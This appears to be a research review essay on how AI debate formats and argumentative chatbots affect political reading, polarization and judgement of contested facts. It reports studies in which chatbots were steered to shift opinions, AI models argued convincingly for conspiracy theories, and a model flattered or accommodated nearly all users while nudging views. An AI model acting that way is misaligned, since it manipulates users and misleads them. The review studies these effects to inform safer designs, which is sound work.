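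So an AI that joins a conversation can get more arguments into it. But the experiments measured what people mentioned, which is closer to awareness of the other side than to fairness towards it. The other groups also received no extra arguments in any form, so a list on the screen might have worked just as well. Rahman and colleagues' comparison of an AI debate with a single adviser has a similar limit, because the debate added a second side as well as changing the format.

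Interaction itself may not add much. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports on a study in which AI programs persuaded people to moderate their political views. Long conversations and customised messages seemed to work no better than a single basic argument. Those programs were meant to persuade, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a tool that presents both sides. But it is consistent with the null result for debates, and it makes the added complexity of an interactive format harder to justify.

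A debate's characters and its turn-taking may also have different effects. To separate them, a study could vary each independently while keeping the arguments the same in every group. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) used a similar design in its main experiment, separately varying whether a participant's partner was a person or an AI and whether the participant read the partner's prepared paragraphs or discussed the topic live.

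It could also test readers in a discussion after they have used the system. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants first talked to a chatbot that was balanced, opposed them or agreed with them. They then discussed the same question, whether economic growth can help environmental protection, with another discussion partner until the two reached a consensus. Such a discussion would show whether readers can use what they have learned when somebody disagrees with them, which a stance rating cannot measure.

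### A fixed cast or one the reader chooses

Most readers in the study by Shi and colleagues did not use their control over the cast heavily. They added about one new character per round but edited a character's description only about once every five rounds. Some used the control well. Several deliberately chose characters who would make for a good debate. One created a foreigner with no ties to America to comment on corporate tax, and another created a cat to speak on animal testing.

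Others started with their preferred side. In nearly half of the debate sessions (75 of 156), readers ran more rounds, spent less time on each, and tended to choose characters who supported the proposal. One participant who knew little about space picked an aerospace engineer and a resource economist to learn about the benefits of colonising it, then gradually brought in other perspectives. This is a sensible way to learn about an unfamiliar subject, but it only works if the reader keeps going. Someone looking up student debt on her phone may stop after the first round.

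Letting users choose the AI characters may help more outside politics. *Perspectra* (2025) describes a forum where people developing research ideas can choose which AI experts join the discussion, and reports that this choice enhanced critical thinking. But researchers have good reason to invite critics, since finding a flaw early could save them months of work, while a voter who invites critics of her party gets no such reward. I would not expect the benefit to carry over to political reading unless a test showed that it did.

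A reasonable compromise is to start with a cast that represents each main position and let the reader add or remove characters, as long as at least one who disagrees with her remains. She could still ask the tuition campaigner to join the debate about student loans. This would limit selective exposure but not end it, because she could skip everything the remaining opponent says. Nobody has compared such a cast with one that the reader controls completely.

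The characters' biographies need as much care as their number. Participants considered the characters' expertise when deciding whom to include, yet the "aerospace engineer" has no engineering training or experience. An invented profession can lend authority to an unsupported argument. Small details can also change what the characters say. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, giving the characters a gender significantly influenced their political attitudes, especially when they knew each other's gender.

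Shi and colleagues discuss a related problem from earlier research on opinion-sharing websites. Readers use an author's identity to judge whether she has relevant experience, but knowing it also makes them more likely to assume that everyone of that background thinks alike. Shi and colleagues hope that letting readers edit the characters will slow down such judgements. People rarely edited them, so a simpler solution is to label each speaker by her position, such as "opposes forgiveness because of its cost", and leave out the biography. Readers would then also know whom they are inviting.

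### How many rounds, and how much text

Participants ran an average of 1.9 rounds per topic, and each round lasted just under three minutes. Four of them complained that later rounds became less meaningful or repeated earlier comments. Shi and colleagues note that other researchers have also seen models stop producing new ideas once they have settled on an answer. The system did not indicate when another round was unlikely to add anything, so some readers kept generating text that they had little time to read.

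Two rounds are probably enough for most readers, one for opening arguments and one for replies. After that, the system could compare new arguments with those already on the screen and offer another round only if they add something new. Replies are the main thing a debate adds to a plain list, but columns can include them too if the designer puts each objection next to the best answer to it. In either format, though, replies may make a disliked argument easier to dismiss.

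The right amount of text is harder to settle. Some participants found the columns too dense, but one said that the debate's characters "tend to stop at potential angles for the topic" without going into detail, and another could not find a clear solution in the discussion. Either format could show a short claim with the supporting passage one click away, which would serve both readers who want less text and those who want more detail.

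Giving readers the solution they want is riskier, because a verdict at the end makes it easy to skip the arguments and accept the answer, which the debate was supposed to prevent. Shi and colleagues suggest separating the points on which the characters agree from those on which they disagree, then proposing solutions for each. The first step alone would help the student-debt reader. If supporters and opponents of forgiveness agree that fees are too high, she would learn of that agreement, which neither column would have shown her.

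### Cited sources

The team tried retrieving sources for the debate in a pilot but dropped the feature, and now lists retrieval among the improvements future versions need. Participants questioned whether the generated arguments were factual and logically sound but had no way to check, whereas ArgumentSearch at least let readers open the source article.

This matters more in a debate than in most AI answers because the model is more likely to overstate when each character is instructed to support its own stance, and a confidently stated statistic is an effective way to do that. An invented figure will misinform the student-debt reader unless she catches it, and if she does, she may dismiss everything that side has said.

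It may be best to combine the two systems. Two-stance retrieval can find the evidence, and the model can turn each extract into a short claim with a link. Those claims can appear in columns, or characters can voice them without adding any facts. The designer could then switch easily between formats and measure which one readers use more fairly. Until someone shows that the characters help, columns of short, sourced claims are the better default. They cost less to produce, they are easier to check for balance, and the reader can't remove the opposing side.

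## Letting the AI argue with the reader: tone, identity and lasting effects

In the system that Shi and colleagues built, AI characters debate each other and adapt only to each other, whatever the reader thinks. Suppose a reader dismisses the estimate that loan forgiveness would mostly help people on high incomes, because she suspects that a few doctors with huge loans distort it. The characters may never mention doctors, leaving her objection unanswered. A chatbot that argues with her can start from that objection and tell her whether the result changes when researchers leave the doctors out. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) describes debating as a task that requires a speaker to adapt as the exchange unfolds.

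Arguing directly with an AI has drawbacks. A reader who must first state a position may feel obliged to defend it. Arguing also takes effort, and ArguMentor's users largely ignored its chatbots.

*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compared having an AI present the opposing case with having the reader present it, on issues such as voting by mail. Some participants defended their own view against an AI that opposed it, while others played devil's advocate and argued against their own view. Polarization fell further when the AI presented the opposing case, by about 0.2 standard deviations for both issue polarization (the distance between groups' opinions) and affective polarization (the dislike between the groups). People who played devil's advocate against an AI also understood the other side's perspective less well than people who wrote an essay against their own view without an AI.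 Perhaps rebutting the AI distracted them from the view they were supposed to be considering.

### Friendly and hostile chatbots

The chatbot's manner may affect how a reader thinks about the argument. In *Debate Chatbots to Facilitate Critical Thinking on YouTube* (Tanprasert et al., 2024), 36 Americans watched videos that supported their views and then argued with a chatbot that took the opposite side. The topics were whether online meetings are better than in-person ones and whether people should tip.

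Each participant debated a chatbot that used one of two styles. The persuasive chatbot explained the advantages of its position while expressing understanding of the participant's. The eristic chatbot, which argued to win, attacked the participant relentlessly and stressed how much they disagreed. The chatbot's profile matched the participant's ethnicity and gender for one topic but not for the other.

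Participants described rethinking their reasoning with every version of the chatbot, even when they rejected what it said. They mostly weighed the persuasive chatbot's arguments, but with the eristic one they mostly strengthened their own arguments and looked for the source of the disagreement. Strengthening one's own case can be a form of confirmation bias, so more thought doesn't necessarily make a reader fairer.

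The chatbot's ethnicity and gender affected only some parts of participants' self-rated critical thinking. The clearest effect was on self-regulation, the habit of checking one's own biases and assumptions, which improved most with a persuasive chatbot that differed from the participant. Because the evidence comes from 36 people assessing their own thinking, it needs replication before anyone designs a chatbot's identity around it.

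The conversations had no significant direct effect on people's stances, though a few participants changed their minds. One moved from supporting tipping to slightly opposing it after the chatbot argued that relying on tips undermines fair wages. Others became surer of their original view because the chatbot repeated itself or offered nothing new, and some persuaded the chatbot to agree with them. When a chatbot gives in so easily, the reader may wrongly think they have refuted the opposing case.

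### Better replies, unchanged opinions

*Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* (Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen, 2025) tested tone on a much larger scale, with 3,303 party supporters in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each participant named the political issue that mattered most to them and explained their position. GPT-4 then wrote a counterargument as a reply from a social media user. The researchers randomly varied whether the reply used evidence or emotion, whether it was respectful, whether it showed willingness to compromise, and whether the user claimed to support the participant's party, the opposing party or neither.

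The participant then wrote back. The researchers counted a response as high quality if it was respectful, avoided partisan attacks, and either gave a clear reason for its position or showed willingness to compromise. Respect in the counterargument raised the chance of such a response by nine percentage points, evidence by six and willingness to compromise by five. Leaving out any party label added another four or five points. The researchers estimate that 47% of responses would be high quality with the best combination of features, compared with 24% with the worst.

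People also rated arguments as weaker and their author as less well informed when the wording was disrespectful, whether the argument relied on evidence or emotion. But evidence and willingness to compromise still improved people's responses to rude messages.

None of these features changed participants' positions or how certain they were, so the good counterarguments persuaded people no more than the bad ones did. Because everyone received a counterargument, the experiment can't show whether receiving one moved opinions. Participants had also picked the issue they cared about most, which probably made their opinions unusually hard to shift.

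Evidence and respect in the counterargument made participants say they were more open to other viewpoints. But only about half clicked a link to more information about the issue, and no feature of the counterargument reliably changed that share. So a courteous chatbot may get a more thoughtful response from the student-debt reader without leading her to read more about the other side.

### Steering readers towards the middle

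A chatbot did shift people's opinions when it was instructed to. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) ran two preregistered trials with American adults, excluding people who already held the middle position. In the first, 811 participants rated US support for Ukraine on a seven-point scale, from ending all support to doing whatever it takes to help Ukraine win, and then talked to GPT-4o for up to six minutes. In the treatment group, the chatbot was instructed to move them to the middle option, keeping support at its current level. It had one set of fact-checked arguments for people who wanted less support and another for people who wanted more.

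In that group, 33% of participants moved closer to the middle and 5% moved further away, compared with 9% and 7% in the control group. Average distance from the middle fell by 0.39 points (about 0.42 standard deviations) more in the treatment group than in the control group. The treatment also narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives from 1.86 points to 1.58.

About a month later, Walter invited the participants to a second survey, using a different researcher name and survey design so that they would not connect the two studies. Of the original participants, 70% took part, and the effect was still statistically significant. This is some of the better evidence that a single conversation can have a lasting effect on a political opinion, and the disguise makes it less likely that people were giving the answer they thought the researcher wanted.

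Walter calls the control group's chatbot neutral, but its instructions were to confirm people's existing views and leave them more confident. The trial therefore compared a chatbot that pushed people towards the middle with one that agreed with them. The agreeable chatbot barely changed people's stated positions, so most of the difference probably came from the one that pushed them towards the middle. Still, the agreeable chatbot may have kept some people from softening their views as they would have after a neutral conversation.

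Feelings about opponents changed much less. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards people with a very different opinion on Ukraine, and whether such people shared their moral values. Neither rating differed reliably between the groups, although people in the treatment group said they understood their opponents better. In Walter's second trial, on immigration, the AI raised belief in shared moral values by 2.9 points out of 100 but had no significant effect on understanding. These results are too inconsistent for anyone to promise that a chatbot like this improves how people see each other.

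Readers can also move to the middle without weighing evidence more fairly, since someone who wanted more aid for Ukraine might have had good reasons for that view.

### A stand-in for the other party

A chatbot can also speak for the other side without trying to win the argument. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) asked a chatbot to answer as a typical member of the opposing party and told participants to find out how that party's members think. The researchers call this synthetic contact, after the theory that contact between groups reduces prejudice. They ran five preregistered studies with 3,960 Democrats and Republicans in total.

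The researchers first measured how much people dislike talking to political opponents. Participants chose repeatedly between a three-minute conversation about immigration and time spent thinking about their own death, and the researchers adjusted that time until the two options seemed equally unpleasant. The average was 9.65 minutes with a human opponent and 5.06 minutes with an AI speaking for the opposing party. A designer who wants people to hear the other side can therefore get them to start more easily with an AI, although most people would still find the conversation unpleasant.

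In another study, 679 Democrats spent ten minutes either talking to a chatbot that spoke as a Republican, debating cats and dogs with a chatbot, or playing the video game Space Invaders. Those who talked to the Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29 out of 100 for warmth, compared with 17 in both other groups. The conversation about pets was also polite, so the difference can't come simply from chatting pleasantly with an AI.

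The chatbots seem to have worked by correcting false impressions. Democrats in an earlier study had greatly underestimated how much Republicans care about buying environmentally friendly products. The Republican chatbot also understated this concern, scoring 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with an average of 3.7 among real Republicans. But its score was closer to the truth than the Democrats' estimates had been, and their estimates improved after the conversation. In an AI rating of the transcripts, the chatbots speaking for the other party likewise differed from the cats-and-dogs chatbots more in how much they contradicted stereotypes than in how friendly they were.

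In a study of 1,069 people from both parties, the chatbot also affected behaviour. After five minutes with it, 67% chose a real conversation with someone from the opposing party over three minutes of thinking about death, compared with 61% after the conversation about pets. The difference is small, but this measure is more convincing than a warmth rating because participants had to go through with whatever they chose.

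Most of the added warmth disappeared within a week. In the final study, 1,104 Democrats talked for five minutes with either the Republican chatbot or the one about pets. Immediately afterwards, warmth was 9.8 points higher among those who had talked with the Republican chatbot. A week later, among the 84% of participants who returned, the difference was 1.0 point and no longer statistically significant. An analysis of ranks, which is better suited to ratings bunched near zero, suggested that about a fifth of the effect remained. Regular conversations might preserve more of it, but the researchers did not test that.

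Readers may learn as much from the other party's agreement as from its disagreement. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested chatbots that shared the participant's party but disagreed with them, or represented the other party but agreed. Both contradict the assumption that you can tell what someone thinks from their party, and the study reports that talking with such chatbots reduced polarization. For student debt, a designer could create a Republican character who supports forgiveness, as long as they don't present that unusual opinion as typical.

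### Why the results on polarization differ

*DeliberationBench* found no such benefit. Three quarters of its participants discussed one of twelve policy topics with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, while the rest chatted about travel. On a scale from 0 to 10, the policy conversations widened the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.03 points, which could easily be chance. In earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals, the gap had shrunk by 0.31 points.

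The gap between Democrats and Republicans can stay the same even when many people change their minds, for example if both groups become one point more favourable to a proposal. Participants' opinions also became slightly more spread out, but not significantly more than in the travel group (p = 0.07), so the conversations may not have been the cause.

| Study | What the AI did | Comparison | Main result |
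|---|---|---|---|
| Walter's Ukraine trial | Argued for the middle option | A chatbot that confirmed the participant's view | Opinions 0.39 points closer to the middle on a seven-point scale, with little change in feelings |
| Final study by Lira Luttges and colleagues | Answered as a typical Republican | A chatbot that discussed cats and dogs | Democrats 9.8 points warmer out of 100 at first, 1.0 after a week |
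| *DeliberationBench* | Discussed policy proposals | A chatbot that discussed travel | No sign that the parties' opinions moved closer |

The instructions probably explain much of the difference in the effects on opinions. Walter's chatbot was instructed to move people towards a target position from both sides, so the gap between liberals and conservatives was bound to shrink if the persuasion worked. The models in *DeliberationBench* were only discussion partners. The researchers suggest that these models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but their analysis does not confirm this. A deliberative poll also gives people much more than a ten-minute chat does. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, question competing experts and talk in small groups with people who disagree.

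Opinions and feelings are different outcomes, and each study concentrated on one of them. The studies by Walter and by Lira Luttges and colleagues both used a 100-point warmth scale, but they asked about different people. Walter's participants rated people with a different opinion on Ukraine, and started at just over 50. The Democrats in the synthetic contact studies rated Republicans in general, and those in the comparison groups gave them only 17. These Democrats had far more room to become warmer than Walter's participants did, and perhaps more false impressions to lose.

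When the control group chats about pets or travel, a difference between groups could come from anything connected with discussing politics. Walter's control group discussed Ukraine, which removes that problem, but the chatbot's encouragement could then account for some of the difference. No comparison group in the three studies received a short written summary of the other side's views. That would be the most useful control for a designer, since a summary costs less to provide than a conversation and takes the reader less effort.

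### One good message or a conversation

Walter's second trial came close to such a test for opinions. Participants rated whether the US should reduce immigration, then talked to an AI, talked to a human who was offered a $1 bonus for moderating the participant's view, or read a list of arguments. The AI and the human persuaders had the same list, which covered both sides. All three groups moved toward the middle on average, with no significant differences between them. The written list produced the largest shift, and the human persuaders produced the smallest, which was not significant by itself.

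People enjoyed the AI conversation most and felt that it addressed their concerns best. But enjoyment did not predict who would change their mind once Walter controlled for how much people had learned and how much they trusted the source. He also found that people's views shifted less when the AI gave them more arguments. This may mean that too many arguments put people off, or just that stubborn participants kept the AI arguing for longer.

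The clearest test of conversation comes from work on conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. An AI then argued against the theory, drawing on the reasons they gave. The same researchers had previously found unusually large effects from such dialogues, and here they examined which features of the dialogues mattered.

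In an experiment with 903 believers, belief fell by 14.6 points out of 100 after a full dialogue, 11.8 points after a single message written in reply to the person's reasons, and 1.4 points after an unrelated conversation. After adjusting for starting beliefs, the researchers estimate that the single message had 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. More people dropped out of the dialogue (5.1%) than the single message (0.8%). If everyone who dropped out had kept their original belief, that estimate would rise to about 82%.

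So a conversation may add something, but most of the benefit seems to come from the first reply. That reply addressed the person's own reasons, and the experiment didn't test a generic message, which might not work as well. On political topics, tailoring may be unnecessary. Petrova's report described longer and customised exchanges that worked no better than one basic argument. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) adds that the topics were immigration and school teaching, and that the AI always argued against the participant's original view. A generic reply may be enough on immigration because most people have heard similar reasons for and against it, but someone who believes in a conspiracy may rely on an obscure detail that only a tailored answer would cover.

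In a separate experiment with 1,290 believers, Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the dialogue at a time. The standard version reduced belief by 10.9 points.

| Change to the dialogue | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9 |
| Instructions to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
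| Instructions to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing the facts and reasoning was the only change that made a clear difference. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half of the total, so it could have missed moderate effects. Still, the results give little support to the idea that an AI persuades people mainly by being warm, talkative or apparently neutral.

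For the student-debt reader, a sensible design would ask why she holds her view, give one short reply with sourced evidence on that point, and make further discussion optional. Conspiracy theories are easier to answer, though, because the evidence against many of them is strong, while disagreements about student debt often involve values that facts can't settle.

### Suspicion of political bias

Readers may hear that an AI is biased against their political side before they argue with it. American politicians of both parties have accused chatbots of bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested the effect of such accusations in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. Their 2,144 participants each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change each participant's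 belief in three rounds of conversation.

Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources favouring the opposing party. A stronger version of the warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Belief in the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale without any warning and by 0.86 with the stronger one, a 28% smaller drop. With the milder warning, the drop was 23% smaller. Both warnings reduced persuasion more than a general notice that AI systems have biases that developers try to correct.

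People stayed engaged after seeing the warnings. Those who saw the strong one wrote more and argued back more, which looks like motivated resistance rather than quickly deciding to ignore the source. They were also less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again, which could matter more in the long run because a reader who avoids the tool gets no benefit from it.

The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. It was about as strong when the misconception went against the participant's own party line, so loyalty to a party's policies doesn't seem to explain it. People apparently defended their belief because of who they thought was attacking it.

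In this experiment the AI argued for the consensus among economists, so the warning left more people mistaken. If the AI had argued for something false, the same warning would have protected them. Designers should therefore give readers a way to check whether the accusation is fair, rather than try to make them trust the system regardless of what it says. For instance, they could let readers see how the system answers someone with the opposite view.

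### The designer's aim

One objection to such strong effects is that a chatbot that argues with readers may replace their bias with its designer's goal. Walter's trial shows how easily this could happen, even with good intentions. He chose the middle of the scale as the target because it seemed neutral, but the middle meant keeping aid to Ukraine at its current level, which is also a policy position.

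An AI model can shift people's opinions even when its instructions don't assign it a position. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) studied 616 British participants, most of whom spoke with GPT-4o for about ten minutes on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Versions of the model instructed to hold one of these positions moved opinions towards it, but the shift was larger towards "not far enough". The version with no assigned position also moved people in that direction. The model flattered or accommodated nearly everyone, which affected how people felt about the conversation but was not linked to whether they changed their minds. Satisfaction ratings would therefore not reveal the influence.

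Disclosure is the simplest remedy. Costello and colleagues found no clear loss of effect when participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and the discussion bot in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* still brought in new arguments when people knew it was an AI. Designers therefore have little reason to hide what a system is for. But if readers who know the goal change their views almost as much as readers who don't, disclosure mainly helps by letting them decline the conversation and hardly protects them once it starts.

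Another remedy is to give the AI no target opinion and the same instructions for both sides. It could present the best evidence against whatever reason the reader gives, then say which questions that evidence doesn't settle. In the conspiracy experiment, instructions to inform worked about as well as instructions to persuade, so a designer may lose little by dropping the target. The results from Frantzi and colleagues show that equal instructions can still have unequal effects, so a designer would need to test the same system on supporters and opponents of student-debt forgiveness and check whether one side gets weaker replies or changes its opinion much more than the other.

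Accuracy checks also help, but true statements can still mislead. Walter had every argument in his Ukraine trial fact-checked. The chatbot's material for people who wanted to cut aid included the line "We don't pay all that much" and put aid at about 0.35% of US economic output. Its material for people who wanted more aid included "We pay a lot" and gave a total of about $175 billion. These figures measure different things, and each reader saw the one chosen to persuade her. A better check would confirm that each figure is correct and that both readers get the same relevant figures.

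*DeliberationBench* offers a way to judge an AI's influence without first agreeing on the right opinion. It checks whether conversations with the AI shift people's views in the same direction as citizens' views shifted after they deliberated together. Across the 65 proposals, the two shifts were positively related. But the researchers don't want developers to train models to match the citizens' shifts, because someone still has to choose what goes into the citizens' briefing materials, and there might sometimes be good reason for a chatbot to move people the other way, such as when it gives them a fact the citizens never heard.

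## When the question has a true answer: debate as a help in judging contested facts

An AI's influence is easier to judge in experiments on factual claims, because researchers can score people's answers for accuracy. They can also measure calibration, which is how closely people's confidence matches their accuracy. A well-calibrated reader who is 80% sure of each of ten answers should get about eight right.

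Most of these experiments come from researchers who want to know whether people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. One proposal is to have two AIs argue for opposite answers while a person decides between them, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare this setup with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer.

### COVID-19 claims and people with firm beliefs

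Rahman and colleagues tested debate on people with firm beliefs about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The study used 121 claims from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks, and another was that hydroxychloroquine consistently improves the outlook for hospital patients.

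Participants judged a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Then either two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, or one copy argued for an assigned side. Both formats lasted three rounds, and participants could ask questions. The AIs could cite web pages, including misinformation that supported the false side, but participants had to rely on the arguments without reading the sources. They then judged the claim again. The researchers collected 448 sessions in each format.

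The last two columns of this table, calculated from the published figures, show how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many changed from right to wrong.

| Beliefs and format | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 43% | 13% |
| Mainstream, single adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% | 42% | 36% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 46% | 17% |
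| Sceptical, single adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% | 49% | 25% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both people with mainstream beliefs and sceptics. Rahman and colleagues report a larger benefit for the mainstream group (15.2 points, against 4.7 for sceptics, which could be due to chance), but these figures compare accuracy after a debate with accuracy after a single adviser. The groups differ mainly because the adviser misled mainstream participants more. When it argued against a correct answer, mainstream participants kept that answer in only 39.5% of sessions, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Perhaps people who distrust official advice are also harder for an AI to mislead. However, a test of whether the format affected the two groups differently was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

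People abandoned fewer right answers after the debate than after hearing from the adviser, although among sceptics that difference could be chance. An adviser that is wrong half the time will often mislead people, and a second debater gives them reasons to resist. That protection is useful, but confirmation bias does harm by keeping people attached to wrong answers, and the debate corrected those no more often than the adviser did.

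There may also have been little confirmation bias to reduce. Before hearing any arguments, sceptics judged the claims almost as accurately as people with mainstream views, so general beliefs about COVID-19 seem to have made little difference to accuracy. Some claims, such as one that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure, have no obvious connection to either view. A better test would measure accuracy separately for claims whose true answer went against the participant's beliefs.

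The Brier score, which reflects both accuracy and calibration and is better when lower, improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after the single adviser. Someone who is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence would score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, slightly better than people did after a debate. At the 60% accuracy people reached with the adviser, the same rule would give 0.24, much better than their 0.335. Mainstream participants who stayed wrong became about 20 points more confident after the adviser, twice the increase after a debate.

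It is hard to credit the debate format with all of this, because participants worked with the single adviser first and had practised on about seven claims before they judged any debates. The researchers also picked only 51 of the 68 participants to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges started the debates hardly more accurate than the full group had been (63.2% against 61.4%), so the selection didn't simply favour the well informed, but careful people may get more out of any set of arguments.

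Rahman and colleagues ran a separate study with AI judges. GPT-4o role-played real participants, using their backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs, and reached 78.5% accuracy when the debaters knew those details. Human judges reached 70.1%, and GPT-4o without an assumed background reached 69.8%. But after a debate, the simulated participants gave the same verdict as the real ones in only 66.1% of cases, no better than GPT-4o without the background (67.9%). Their higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how a debate would affect real sceptics.

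### An assistant that is usually right

The adviser in the COVID-19 study was easy to beat because it was wrong half the time. Participants ended up right in 84% of sessions when it argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If they had reacted in the same way to an adviser that was right a fraction q of the time, then

accuracy = 84% × q + 37% × (1 − q)

This estimate reaches the debate's 70% when the adviser's reliability, q, is about 0.7, so a more reliable adviser could have matched or beaten the debate. The estimate is rough, because people may follow a reliable adviser more readily. A better test would let participants learn how reliable the adviser is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes one such design, in which the adviser is right on either all or half of four introductory claims, then disagrees with the participant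 on a final claim.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four two-choice questions each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants had an AI assistant, GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time, and they knew it was usually but not always right. All of them questioned it freely before giving a final answer, but half first read AI-written arguments for both answers.

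Reading both arguments did not reliably improve accuracy. People who read them answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 69% for people who did not and 75% for the assistant alone. The arguments did make people less ready to follow the assistant. On average, people who had read them roughly tripled the odds they gave to the assistant's answer, while those who had not read them multiplied the odds by five. When the assistant was wrong, people who had read both arguments were right more often, with no clear loss of accuracy when it was right. However, this last finding comes from an exploratory analysis, and the planned tests showed no benefit.

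The arguments also made the Brier score worse, 0.376 against 0.329. Recchia and colleagues explain that people who had not read them mostly deferred to the assistant with high confidence, and the assistant was usually right. Teaching readers to doubt a source can therefore harm their calibration if the source is a good one. (These scores are not comparable with Rahman and colleagues'. They are too high for people who were right about 70% of the time, unless the researchers used a common version of the formula that doubles every score.)

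In a second experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Their confidence in the AI's answer rose during the research even when the answer was wrong. Half also received an AI-written list of points to check, which did not help. They got 73% right, compared with 74% for those without the list. Ten people who did the research without seeing an AI answer also got 73% right.

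Recchia and colleagues attribute the rising confidence to confirmation bias, suggesting that people who found support for any part of the answer became surer of the whole. This is plausible, although hard questions can mislead an unbiased searcher too. For the same reason, source links may not correct a one-sided answer. If the student-debt reader sees the conclusion first, she may use the links to confirm it.

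The adviser's reliability is probably one reason why opposing arguments helped less here than in the COVID-19 study, but the experiments differed in other ways as well:

| | Rahman and colleagues | Recchia and colleagues, first experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Familiar health claims | Specialist questions |
| Opposing arguments | Three rounds with replies | One argument per side, no replies |
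| AI that participants questioned | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 |
| Adviser in the comparison group | Right half the time | Right three quarters of the time |

Without replies, a reader has to find the flaw in each argument herself, which is hard if she doesn't know Lojban. The weaker model may have made this easier in some cases. The researchers studied 72 conversations in which people answered correctly even though the assistant had answered wrongly when asked directly. In 40 of these, people caught the assistant contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. A stronger model would probably contradict itself less often, so this kind of questioning may not work as well now.

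A single adviser can also be made safer without adding an opponent. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could move belief substantially in either direction, and participants trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. But telling the model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to mislead. Nobody has compared an adviser given that instruction with a debate.

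### A test with a newer model

Carro and colleagues used a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.5, to repeat the comparison between debate and a single adviser. The claims concerned ten scientific and technological developments that many people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Each person judged one claim in only one format, which avoids the practice effects in the COVID-19 study.

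Among the 92 people who read a debate on the claim they were judging, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Among the 80 who questioned a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The changes followed the same pattern as in the COVID-19 study. People corrected 35% of their wrong answers after a debate and 41% after questioning the adviser, but they gave up only 11% of their right answers after a debate, compared with 44% after the adviser.

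This time, people's general beliefs did affect their starting answers. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed will probably reject the claim that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights. Before the debate, people with a mistaken general belief about the topic chose the right specific statement 20.0% of the time, compared with 61.7% for people with a correct general belief. After the debate, these figures rose to 44.4% and 70.2%.

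This is closer to a reduction in confirmation bias than anything in the COVID-19 results, because the people whose beliefs had misled them seem to have gained most. But neither group's gain was significant on its own, and a group that abandoned its mistaken beliefs and guessed would also rise from 20% towards 50%. The 57.6% for everyone who read a debate is not far above guessing either, since 92 random guesses would score at least that high about one time in eleven.

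After a debate, people were right more often when they were more confident. When Carro and colleagues combined this group with people who had read a debate before discussing it with others, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 74.0% of answers given with a confidence of at least 75. The researchers also asked some people about a related claim that the debate had not covered. Their accuracy was 58.4%, which was not reliably better than guessing, so it is unclear whether they had learned anything they could apply to other claims.

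AI judges again behaved differently from people. When Claude Sonnet 4 was told to hold a mistaken belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after a debate, whereas people with mistaken beliefs became more accurate. Results also varied between models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Carro and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI judges, found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. People may have gained more because the debaters told them things they did not know.

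Neither the COVID-19 study nor this one compared debate with the obvious alternatives for a search product, a balanced answer or a fact-checker's verdict. Debating a settled fact gives the false side equal time, which can make the two sides seem equally credible. In both studies, some participants abandoned correct answers after a debate.

### From facts to values

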